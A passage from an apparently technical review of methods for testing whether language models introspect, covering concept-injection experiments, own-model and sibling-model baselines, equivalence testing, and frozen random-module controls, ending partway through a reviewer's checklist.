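Atkinson and colleagues also estimated how much each of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. In 32 pairs of models, the average similarity between the two patterns of contributions was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. But every accurate reporter was built on the later saved version and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so longer training could explain some of the gap. Among 100 characters in the early version alone, the correlation between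 similarity and accuracy was only 0.20. A stored fact about Macbeth would also give choices and reports a shared source.

### Noticing an altered activation

Experimenters can also test whether a model detects a temporary change to its internal state. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. To make a vector for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Adding this vector to the activations changes the model's internal state without changing the text.

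Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's most capable model in the study, noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. It never claimed to notice an injected thought in 100 trials without one, though its underlying false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. The vectors did not make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes does not explain the result.

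Base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, did no better than their false alarms would predict. But Rubin and colleagues' base model could identify an altered sentence when it had to choose one of nine. Its accuracy fell from 90 to 38 percent when the researchers altered layer 6 instead of layer 0, so a poor score on one version of the test doesn't show a general inability.

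Singh and colleagues object that, in Lindsey's trials, a model would get the same score by detecting anything unusual. They added a condition that pushes the model towards a concept through text alone, with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi." A model that specifically detects changes to its activations should not report an injection in these trials. They tested open models because Claude's activations are not available outside Anthropic.

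When the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "nothing", the models often called the obsessive text an injected thought. Gemma 3 27B gave that answer in 48.5 percent of trials with the text, 10.9 percent of trials with a real injection, and none of the trials with neither. But the models had no option to report an altered prompt, so "injected thought" may have been the closest available answer.

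Adding "altered prompt" as a possible answer makes the test fairer. With the main prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored near chance and Qwen3-32B mostly answered "nothing". With a more conversational prompt, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Altered prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
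| Added obsessive text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because the model called real injections "injected thought" and "altered prompt" about equally often. But the table also contains some evidence against this conclusion. If the three kinds of trial are equally common, an answer of "injected thought" is correct $40.2/(40.2+17.3+11.7)$, or 58 percent, of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The model also missed the obsessive text in most trials, which it should have noticed if it were detecting anything unusual. However, the results varied a lot between concepts, and the researchers had chosen the injection settings that gave the best detection.

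Those settings also limit the comparison with Claude. Llama 3.1 70B detected injections best at layer 2 of 80, whereas Lindsey's injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model. Changing activations so early is close to changing the words themselves, so confusing the two is less surprising. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could repeat a sentence and also name a concept injected while they were reading it, which suggests they can keep the two apart, although the question specified which one to report.

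Singh and colleagues don't claim that the models lack introspection, but they say that even a perfect score with three answers would not prove that the models have it. A simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large could be accurate without representing those activations as the model's own.

### Injecting random directions

Injecting a random vector tests whether the model responds to the concept or to any disturbance. Claude Opus 4.1 detected random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were as large as a concept vector at four times the usual strength.

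*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper contrast between concept vectors and random vectors. The models had to say which of ten words the researchers had altered, or answer "none". With concept vectors, three open models named the right word in 44 to 66 percent of trials on average. With random vectors of the same size, they scored below the 10 percent expected from guessing among the words. This counts against the idea that the models detect any large enough disturbance. But Zou and colleagues chose the layer, the strength and the 300 concepts because they worked well, and the random vectors had no such advantage.

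A random vector may also go undetected for reasons unrelated to its lack of meaning, since some directions are evidently easier to detect than others. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a simple linear formula applied to the concept vectors explained 44 percent of the variation in how often models detected them.

Rubin and colleagues' results show that a model can locate injected random vectors very well. Half of their trials used concept vectors and half used random ones, and the released base model was right 89.6 percent of the time overall. Even if it had been right every time with concept vectors, it would still have been right $2 \times 89.6 - 100 = 79.2$ percent of the time with random ones. The injected vectors were four times as long as a typical activation vector and were added at the first layer, and the model could not answer "none".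 A strong, early disturbance therefore seems easy to locate whatever its content.

Lederman and Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models can detect an injected concept without reliably identifying it, and that they often guess a common word. Some of those guesses will be right by luck. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which injects concepts into models shown a plain grey image, controls for this by also scoring each answer against an unrelated concept. A model gets credit only for naming the injected concept more often than expected by chance.

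## Using another trained model as the baseline

Random preferences prevent a model from using general knowledge to answer questions about itself. Another approach is to allow such answers and test whether the model predicts or explains its own behaviour better than a second trained model with the same information does.

The second model, unlike an untrained network, can interpret the questions and has learned roughly how language models behave, so its score measures how well that general knowledge predicts the first model's behavior. Let $A_{i \to j}$ be the accuracy of model $i$ at predicting model $j$. The own-model advantage of model 1 is $A_{1 \to 1} - A_{2 \to 1}$.

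Model 1 might have this advantage only because it is better at prediction in general, so experimenters should run the comparison in both directions. Suppose that each score is the sum of the predictor's skill, the target's predictability and a bonus $b$ for predicting oneself. Skill and predictability then cancel:

$$(A_{1 \to 1} - A_{2 \to 1}) + (A_{2 \to 2} - A_{1 \to 2}) = 2b$$

### Predicting one's own answers

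Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, asked language models how they would behave in hypothetical situations. One prompt lists Laos, Peru and Fiji and asks for the next country. If a model answers "Togo", then it should say "o" when asked in a separate conversation what the second character of its answer would be. Other questions asked whether the model would give an even number or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to reply without writing out their reasoning first.

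At first, the models predicted their own behaviour little better than a rule that always gives the most common answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on six datasets kept out of training.

| Model to predict | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
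|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

The formula gives a bonus of about 15 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 percent after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap. But GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 points better than other models predicted it.

The fine-tuned models could also estimate, to some extent, how likely their answers were, although their training examples contained only the most likely answer. On a task about sequences of animals, the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour. Training the other model on Llama's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3.

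In other tasks, the models could not reliably predict the third word of their output, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether an opinion in the prompt would bias their answer. The training also did not consistently improve their performance on tests of self-knowledge that were less similar to the training tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

### Is simulating the answer enough?

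Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by self-simulation, in which the network computes the answer it would give and then works out the property in question before writing anything. Singh and colleagues say this limits what the result shows, since such a model needs no separate knowledge of its own habits. A reader of the team's forum post, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, similarly objected that the original question and the hypothetical one probably trigger much the same process. The reply accepted that this was possible and said the team was not claiming anything "very self-aware and sophisticated".

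Self-simulation would explain the failures. A network can compute "Togo" in a single step, but the name of a story's main character may depend on many words the network has not yet written.

It would also explain another of the study's results. The researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it what had changed. On prompts where its new answers differed from its old ones, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time. A stored description of its old habits would have been out of date, whereas a simulation changes automatically when the model does. This is therefore evidence against the stored-fact explanation that remained open for randomly trained preferences.

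Simple algebra shows how large an advantage self-simulation could produce. Suppose that every model predicts others by working out what it would do itself. It manages this with probability $s$, and otherwise guesses correctly with probability $g$. Let $a$ be the share of questions on which the outside model would give the same answer as the target, and suppose that when they differ, the property still matches with probability $g$. Then

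$$A_{1 \to 1} = s + (1-s)g$$

$$A_{2 \to 1} = s\,[a + (1-a)g] + (1-s)g$$

and the own-model advantage is

$$A_{1 \to 1} - A_{2 \to 1} = s(1-a)(1-g)$$

The advantage shrinks steadily as the two models become more alike, and disappears when they always agree. Simulation would therefore produce an advantage over a very different model, but it would not as easily explain an advantage over one that nearly always gives the same answers.

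Lindsey takes the middle position that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they have access to the abstractions they have learned, but that these experiments don't show that models are aware of their own processing.

### Explaining internal computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) moved the comparison from a model's answers to its internal activity. They kept a target model fixed and fine-tuned other models, called explainers, to give three kinds of explanation:

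- *Feature descriptions.* The explainer receives a direction in the target's activations and describes the text that activates it, such as city names.
- *Activation patching.* The researchers replace some of the target's activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether and how the answer changes.
- *Input ablation.* The target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, and the explainer predicts what it would answer without the hint.

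When the explainer started as a copy of the target, it predicted the outcomes of patching and ablation better than the other model did. The table shows how often explainers got the whole outcome right.

| Task | Target | Copy of the target | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Input ablation | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
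| Input ablation | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Averaging over both directions gives a bonus of about 8 points for patching and 16 for ablation.

Much of the patching advantage does not come from reading the target's activations. Li and colleagues also trained explainers that never received the replacement activation. The Qwen explainer trained this way still scored 59.9 percent on its own outcomes, nearly 6 points more than the Llama explainer that did receive the activation. This remaining advantage probably comes from having learned how Qwen tends to answer such questions.

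The researchers compared several explainers of Llama-3.1-8B on feature descriptions. A language model graded descriptions of sparse autoencoder features out of 100. For complete activations, the score was 100 times the correlation between the activity the description implied and the real activity.

| Explainer | Similarity to the target's activations | Feature score | Complete-activation score |
|---|---|---|---|
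| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | Identical | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained translation | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random initial translation | Not reported | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Performance generally rose with similarity, and Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned versions of a model explain it better than other models do. But Llama-3-8B, a different model, did as well as the target. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, the version of it trained to follow instructions scored 57.1, Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5.

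The two rows for the 70-billion-parameter model show how much the format of the activations matters. This model's activations have twice as many numbers as the target's, so it needs a layer that translates the target's activations into its own format. The same explainer model scored nearly three times as high on complete activations when that layer started from a translation that already aligned the two models instead of from random weights. An outside model can therefore do badly because it cannot interpret the format of the target's activations, even if the target has no special knowledge of itself.

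### A sibling from another random seed

To separate self-knowledge from these other advantages, experimenters need an outside model that is as similar to the target as possible.

| Outside model | What it shares with the target | What the target's advantage could still come from |
|---|---|---|
| Model from another family | General knowledge | Any difference between the models |
| Sibling from another random seed | Architecture, training data and most behaviour | The target's particular weights and internal code |
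| Fine-tuned variant of the target | Most of the weights and internal code | Behaviour that fine-tuning changed |

A sibling model has the same architecture and training data as the target but starts from different random weights. It learns to behave in much the same way, but its neurons need not play the same roles. In a test like that of Binder and colleagues, the sibling would train on the target's behaviour. If it then predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself, the target's advantage in the original test would come from the kind of model it is. In a test of internal explanations, the sibling might do worse only because its internal representations differ from the target's, so experimenters should also include a fine-tuned variant of the target, which can interpret the target's representations.

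Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, included siblings among 21 open models. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured a model's preference directly:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

Here $P(S)$ is the probability the model assigns to a sentence $S$. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better and calculated a second preference, $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$, from the probabilities of its possible replies. If a model can introspect, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a near-identical model.

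The more similar two models were, the better one model's statements matched the other's direct preferences. A model's statements did not match its own preferences significantly better than they matched its siblings' preferences, and the match was significantly worse only for clearly unrelated models. Self-simulation predicts this pattern.

The result leaves open whether fine-tuned models have an own-model advantage, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves. Before such training, the models in the earlier study also barely beat simple guessing. Stated and direct preferences agreed only weakly overall, so there was little room for an own-model advantage to appear.

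Studies without sibling models disagree on whether models predict themselves better than other models do. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models without fine-tuning on tasks such as predicting a given word of their own output. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models did ($p = 0.021$), but similarity between the predicting model and its target could explain this. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned their models and found no consistent advantage for self-prediction over 20 seeds.

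### Questions on which the models differ

The own-model advantage can also be too small to detect because the models behave alike. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) estimates how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it:

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.8 and $c$ is 0.9, about 21 percent of the reliable variation is specific to the model. Self-knowledge could add at most that much, because a model may be unable to report some of its stable quirks.

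*Masked by Consensus* (2026) shows how much the choice of questions can matter. It trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. On a random sample of questions, the comparison gave no good evidence of private knowledge. Many questions are hard for every model, so another model's activations also reveal the difficulty. When one model's activations predicted its own correctness better, they also predicted other models' correctness well, which suggests that they were more informative in general.

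On factual questions where the models disagreed, however, probes on a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent for all three models tested. This is better evidence of information specific to each model. But the three models came from different families, so another model from the same family might have the same information. A probe also cannot show that the model can report that information.

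### Reporting the temperature

A model can appear to report on itself when it is only interpreting evidence that anyone could see. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this with a person who wakes up, looks at a thermometer reading taken during sleep and correctly reports a fever. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider could otherwise run a copy of the model.

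Their experiment concerned temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. If the network gives word $i$ a score of $z_i$, the program picks that word with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Raising the temperature $T$ shifts probability from the highest-scoring word to less likely ones. An earlier study described a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly classified its own temperature as high or low.

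The new study repeated the test with four GPT and Gemini models but varied the style and subject of the sentence. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, and when asked for a factual one, they nearly always reported a low one, whatever the real setting. The researchers then showed each model's prompts and sentences to the other models. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and neither kind of judgment was better than chance.

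This is good evidence that the reports reflected style. It is weaker evidence about privileged access in general, because temperature is unusually hard for a network to detect. The program applies it after the network has computed its scores, so the network can detect it only through the words that come out. The network could still have a small advantage over outsiders if it detected that it had given those words low scores, but these models evidently did not use that clue.

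### Describing activations without seeing them

Some researchers use one language model to describe another's activations in words. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) gave a model the original text instead of the activations to test whether such descriptions contain anything beyond that text.

In one task, the target model read the name of a country, and the describer had to name the country's currency from the target model's activations. Averaged over six such tasks, the better of two description methods was right 64 percent of the time with Llama 3.1 8B, and so was the same model given only the text. With Ministral 8B, the description method scored 61 percent, and the model given only the text scored 68 percent.

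The researchers then taught a target model facts about invented people, such as their favourite food. A describer that had not learned these facts could recover none of them from the target's activations. After the researchers taught the describer the same facts, it was right 24 percent of the time on average. But the describer was right 27 percent of the time when the target had never learned the facts, so it seems to have been reporting its own knowledge.

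The text-only baseline matters for natural behaviour too. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict whether a prompt change would alter a model's behaviour. For example, one agent had to predict whether renaming a function's parameters would stop a model from misdescribing the function. Three tools for reading activations did not improve the agents' accuracy over reading the conversation alone.

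These results show that the describers failed to extract private information from the activations, which may still have contained some. In Li and colleagues' patching experiment, removing the replacement activation lowered the Qwen explainer's score by 4 points, so that explainer did use information from the activation that it could not get from the text.

### Do a model's own explanations help others predict it?

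Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judged explanations by how much they helped other models predict behaviour. A model might predict whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Another model, the predictor, then has to guess what it would say about a similar patient. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

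NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, and the two values of $A$ are the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. For the baseline, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Other model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
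| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

A model's own explanations helped more than another model's in every family, and all five differences were statistically significant. But another model's explanations provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. In the study's overall results, one point of NSG corresponded to about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, so the advantage of a model's own explanations is roughly 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points.

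A model that reasons in writing before it answers can also base its explanation on that reasoning, which the other model never sees. Mayne and colleagues therefore stress the result for Gemma 3, the only family that does not reason this way. Gemma 3's advantage was the smallest but still positive, which suggests that access to the reasoning does not fully account for the advantage.

Similarity between models could still account for the advantage of a model's own explanations. Two models can give the same diagnosis for different reasons, and a model that explains its own reasons will usually describe those of a model in the same family better than those of an unrelated model. The researchers excluded explanations from models in the same family, but these would have been a useful baseline too. If they helped as much as the model's own explanations, the advantage would not depend on private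 access.

### When two models differ in both architecture and training

GPT-4o and Llama 70B differ in architecture, training data and fine-tuning. Having each model predict the other cancels differences in general skill, but not every mismatch between the two. Language models split words into tokens in different ways, for example, which could make it harder for one model to predict the second character of another's answer.

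An own-model advantage also doesn't show that training produced any self-knowledge. An experimenter could take two networks with random weights and train a small readout on each one's activations to predict some property of the first network's output. The first network's readout would probably do better because it has access to the computation that produces this output, even though neither network has learned anything about itself. Another trained model is therefore a good baseline for testing privileged access, but a claim about learning still requires comparison with an untrained copy or a frozen random module.

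An experimenter could separate the effects of architecture and training data by training four models, one for each combination of two architectures and two datasets. Each target model would then have two baselines, one that differs only in architecture and one that differs only in data. A third baseline, with the same architecture and data but a different random seed, would show how much of the target's advantage remains. Comparing saved versions from different stages of training could then show whether that remaining advantage grows as the models learn.

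## Judging a tie, a gain and a failed control

These experiments usually have one of three outcomes: the trained self-model and the control score about the same, the self-model scores higher, or the control fails at the task altogether. Any of these results is easy to overinterpret.

### When two arms tie

In the changing world, Xie's integrated agents scored only slightly higher than agents with no self-monitoring ($d = 0.15$, $p = 0.67$). This doesn't show that self-monitoring does nothing, because a significance test measures only how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero. With few runs, even a large difference may not be surprising.

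A confidence interval is more informative. With $n$ runs per arm, the standard error of $d$ is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} + \frac{d^2}{4n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{20} + \frac{0.15^2}{80}} \approx 0.32$$

and the 95 percent interval is $0.15 \pm 1.96 \times 0.32$, or about −0.5 to 0.8. In the units of Xie's score, the integrated agents could be anywhere from 15 percent worse to 25 percent better than agents with no self-monitoring. An experiment that can't rule out a 25 percent improvement hasn't shown that self-monitoring is useless.

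Phua similarly notes that an experiment with 20 seeds per arm has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if $d$ is at least about 0.9. If the true $d$ were 0.5, about two in three such experiments would miss it.

To show that two arms perform equally well, researchers need an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual version, called two one-sided tests. Researchers choose a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They then test whether they can reject a true difference of $-\delta$ or lower, and whether they can reject one of $\delta$ or higher. If they can reject both at the 5 percent level, they can conclude that the arms are equivalent within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

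Suppose the margin is $d = 0.2$ and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of success. If the arms are truly identical, the number of runs per arm is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{0.95} + z_{0.90})^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 428$$

The first $z$ value comes from the 5 percent error rate, and the second comes from splitting the 20 percent chance of failure between the two ends of the margin. Lakens's table gives 429 seeds, more than 21 times as many as Xie used. With 20 seeds, the narrowest margin that gives an 80 percent chance of success is about 0.93.

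Even 429 seeds are enough only if the true difference is zero. If it were 0.15, just 0.05 inside the margin, the test would need nearly 5,000 seeds per arm. Few studies of self-models can run that many. With fewer seeds, a study can still report the interval and claim only that the experiment rules out gains above its upper end.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analyzed a real comparison of two ways of training an image model, with two runs per method. The methods differed by 0.006 in AUROC, within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test failed ($p = 0.33$). Knopov and Shvai estimate that two runs per method had only about a 3 percent chance of establishing equivalence. An 80 percent chance would require 12 runs per method if the methods were identical, and 42 if the true difference were the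 one observed.

These estimates depend on how much scores vary between runs, which researchers often measure in a small pilot. When Knopov and Shvai simulated pilots of five runs per arm, two-thirds led to a main experiment that was too small. Planning with a cautious upper estimate of the variance mostly fixed this, but required about one and a half times as many runs.

They also warn that a small set of runs can miss rare failures. If one run in ten fails, a set of five has a 59 percent chance of containing no failures, so two arms with different failure rates can look equivalent. One of Phua's 20 agents had no insight even with its self-model intact, so reviewers should ask to see every run, not only the averages.

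Researchers can sometimes save runs by using the same seeds in both arms and analysing the difference within each pair. If scores in each arm have variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between paired scores is $\rho$, the variance of each difference is

$$2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, 214 pairs are enough instead of 428 unpaired runs per arm. But if the correlation is negative, pairing increases the number of runs needed. Knopov and Shvai found correlations of −0.23 and −0.44 in two comparisons of small image networks, and one comparison would have needed 18 pairs but only 14 unpaired runs per arm. Xie's paired test of the integrated and add-on agents gave about the same *p*-value as an unpaired test on the rounded averages gives, so the correlation there was probably close to zero.

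The same seed may not give both arms the same initial weights. If one arm has an extra module, creating it uses up random numbers, so any layer the program creates afterwards starts with different weights than in the other arm. Creating the shared layers first avoids this.

Even a proven tie applies only to the measure tested. Phua's lesion removed the agents' insight without affecting their accuracy, so when task scores tie, the self-model may still hold accurate information about the agent, and the agent may even use it.

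### When the trained module wins

If agents with a trained self-model outperform agents with a frozen random module, the trained module may help or the random one may hurt. An arm with no module helps distinguish these explanations. If it matches the trained arm, the self-model brought no overall gain. If it scores between the two, harm from the random module explains part of the gap. The trained and random arms can also differ in four ways unrelated to self-knowledge.

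The simplest is the scale of the module's output. If the next layer multiplies an output $m$ by a weight $v$, the gradient on $v$ is proportional to $m$, so one step of plain gradient descent changes the product $vm$ by an amount proportional to $m^2$. If the random module's outputs are ten times smaller, the next layer learns to use them 100 times more slowly. Adam, the training method that Xie and Phua used, rescales the gradients, which reduces the factor to about ten. To prevent this, researchers can rescale the random outputs so that each has the same mean and variance as its trained counterpart.

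The random module should not copy the trained module's correlations, because it could then keep some of the learned content it is supposed to remove. *HalfNet* (2026) describes layers with random weights but a learned pattern of correlations, and finds that this pattern captures much of the predictive power of fully trained layers.

In *Borrowed Geometry*, a controller for a simulated robot arm succeeded on 60 percent of attempts when it used one frozen layer of a trained language model, and on about 1 percent with a random version of that layer. But the random version lacked the usual scaling of attention scores, which could have caused the failure. A second random network with the correct scaling scored 0 percent in a single run, so the missing scaling probably doesn't explain the gap. The 60 percent result is also unstable, because one of the three runs with the trained layer fell to zero.

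A random module may also be badly conditioned, meaning it shrinks some directions of its input far more than others. Its condition number is the ratio of its strongest stretch to its weakest. For a matrix of independent normal numbers, this is typically about 300 when the matrix maps 64 inputs to 64 outputs, but only about 4 when it maps 96 to 32. Plain gradient descent learns to use the weakest direction more slowly than the strongest, by a factor of roughly the square of the condition number. Phua's fixed random projection mapped 64 inputs to 64 outputs, so if its weights were independent, poor conditioning may be why those agents did badly. A random rotation avoids this problem because its condition number is 1.

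Several random draws guard against a single unlucky one. If the trained module were no better than a random draw, the chance that it would beat $m$ random modules is

$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

so researchers need 19 draws to bring this chance down to 5 percent.

Unequal tuning can reverse a result. In 2021, Kevin Lu and colleagues reported that a language model with most of its weights frozen matched or outperformed a fully trained network on images and other non-text tasks. They used a single learning rate (the size of each training step) for nearly every task. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (2021), Rothermel, Li and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with a wide range of learning rates, and the fully trained networks did better on all four.

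| Transformer | Arithmetic on lists | Handwritten digits | Photographs | Photographs, pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, language-trained weights | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Fully trained from random weights | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Fully trained from language-trained weights | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

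The advantage of language-trained frozen weights over random ones survived the retuning. The supposed advantage of freezing did not.

Giving both arms the same learning rate can also favor one of them, because freezing part of a network can change which rate works best. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports such a shift in language models whose first layer was frozen under one common scaling method, though the effect was smaller under the standard method. Each arm needs its own search, with the same number of attempts. If researchers try ten settings for the trained arm and one for the random arm, with one run each, the best of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average by luck alone. Choosing the settings on one set of seeds and comparing the arms on another removes this advantage.

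*A foundation model for energy and radiation systems* (2026) gives an example of a matched comparison. Its trained and random cores had the same data, training budgets and initial values in the small trainable layers around them. The study also kept comparisons of frozen cores separate from comparisons of fully trained ones.

The last difference is the extra gradient that a self-prediction loss sends to the shared layers. Researchers can block it with a stop-gradient, an instruction that makes the training program treat a value as a constant. The stop-gradient has to go where the shared layers feed into the self-model. Xie instead placed one between the self-model's prediction and the part of the agent that chooses actions. This kept the main task from training the self-model through that prediction, but the self-prediction loss could still change the agent's memory. If a gain disappears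 once the stop-gradient is in the right place, the gain probably came from changes to the shared layers.

### When the control cannot do the task

Phua's random-projection agents were too inaccurate to test for noise tolerance. Low accuracy also undermines measures of self-knowledge, because an agent that is guessing can't tell which of its answers are right.

Suppose a task has two equally likely answers and an agent knows the answer on a share $k$ of trials and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is $A = k + (1-k)/2$, so $k = 2A - 1$. The best possible monitor is confident whenever the agent knows the answer and unsure whenever it guesses. All the wrong answers are guesses, and a share $k/A$ of the right answers are known. The monitor ranks those above every wrong answer and ties on the others, so its Type-2 AUROC is

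$$\frac{k}{A} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{k}{A}\right) = \frac{3}{2} - \frac{1}{2A}$$

The same limit applies to agents with partial knowledge if they always choose the answer their information favours and the monitor has no extra information.

| Accuracy | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.94 |

A random arm that is right 60 percent of the time cannot score above 0.67, however good its self-knowledge is. Very high accuracy causes a different problem, because an AUROC computed from only one or two errors is unreliable.

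Ratios can also be uninformative for random controls. One score for sparse autoencoders measures how much a language model's predictions worsen when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations, relative to how much they worsen when zeros replace them. Heap and colleagues point out that this score makes sense only for trained models, because a random model predicts very poorly whatever its activations are.

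Researchers should therefore decide in advance how well both arms must do the basic task before comparing anything else. Phua kept only agents that matched the expert program's action on more than 95 percent of steps. But in the two-cue task, only about 3 percent of steps were reports, so an agent could get every report wrong and still pass. The threshold has to apply to the decision that the second measure is about.

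If the random arm falls short on the basic task, the researchers can rescale its outputs, use a better-conditioned draw or train it for longer. They should judge these repairs only by performance on that task, since otherwise they could stop at whichever version makes the self-model look best. They could also make the task harder for the trained arm until both arms are equally accurate. Dropping agents that fail is riskier. If most of the random arm fails, the survivors are unusually lucky, so the researchers should report the number dropped from each arm in the results table.

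### Why a frozen random module is not an untrained system

Researchers sometimes describe agents with a frozen random module as agents without learned self-knowledge. But only the module is untrained. Suppose the module multiplies its input by a fixed random matrix $W$, and the next layer multiplies the result by $B$. Let $T$ be the matrix that training would have put in place of $W$. If $W$ has an inverse, the next layer can learn $BTW^{-1}$ instead of $B$, and then

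$$(BTW^{-1})\,W = BT$$

The system now computes exactly what it would have computed with the trained module. The learned content is still there, one layer further on.

Earlier work showed how far this adaptation can go. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, froze all the weights of image networks at random values and trained only the numbers that shift and rescale each feature. The networks performed surprisingly well, partly because they learned to switch off about a third of the random features. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained game-playing agents on the output of a frozen random vision network and found that as few as three neurons stayed active. *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (2026) gives mathematical bounds showing how a small, well-chosen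 group of trainable weights can make up for random ones.

Layers before the frozen part can adapt too. In a transformer, the attention score between words $i$ and $j$ is proportional to

$$h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the words' activations. Even if $W_Q$ and $W_K$ never change, training the earlier layers changes the activations and therefore what the model attends to. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* tested this on a task in which the model had to find the value paired with a given key in a list of up to 30 pairs. The fully trained model was right 100 percent of the time, and the model with frozen random $W_Q$ and $W_K$ was right 97 percent of the time. The version that mixed words in the same way for every text, which earlier layers could not influence, was right only 11 percent of the time.

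According to *What Should We Freeze?* (2026), a frozen part keeps computing the same thing only if no trainable weights can affect its inputs. A frozen self-model that reads a trained agent's memory does not meet this condition.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. Does the table include the arm that tests the claim as worded? A claim about learning from the system's own states needs a random-target control as well as a frozen random module.
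2. Is there an arm with no module, so that harm from the random module can't pass for a benefit of the trained one?
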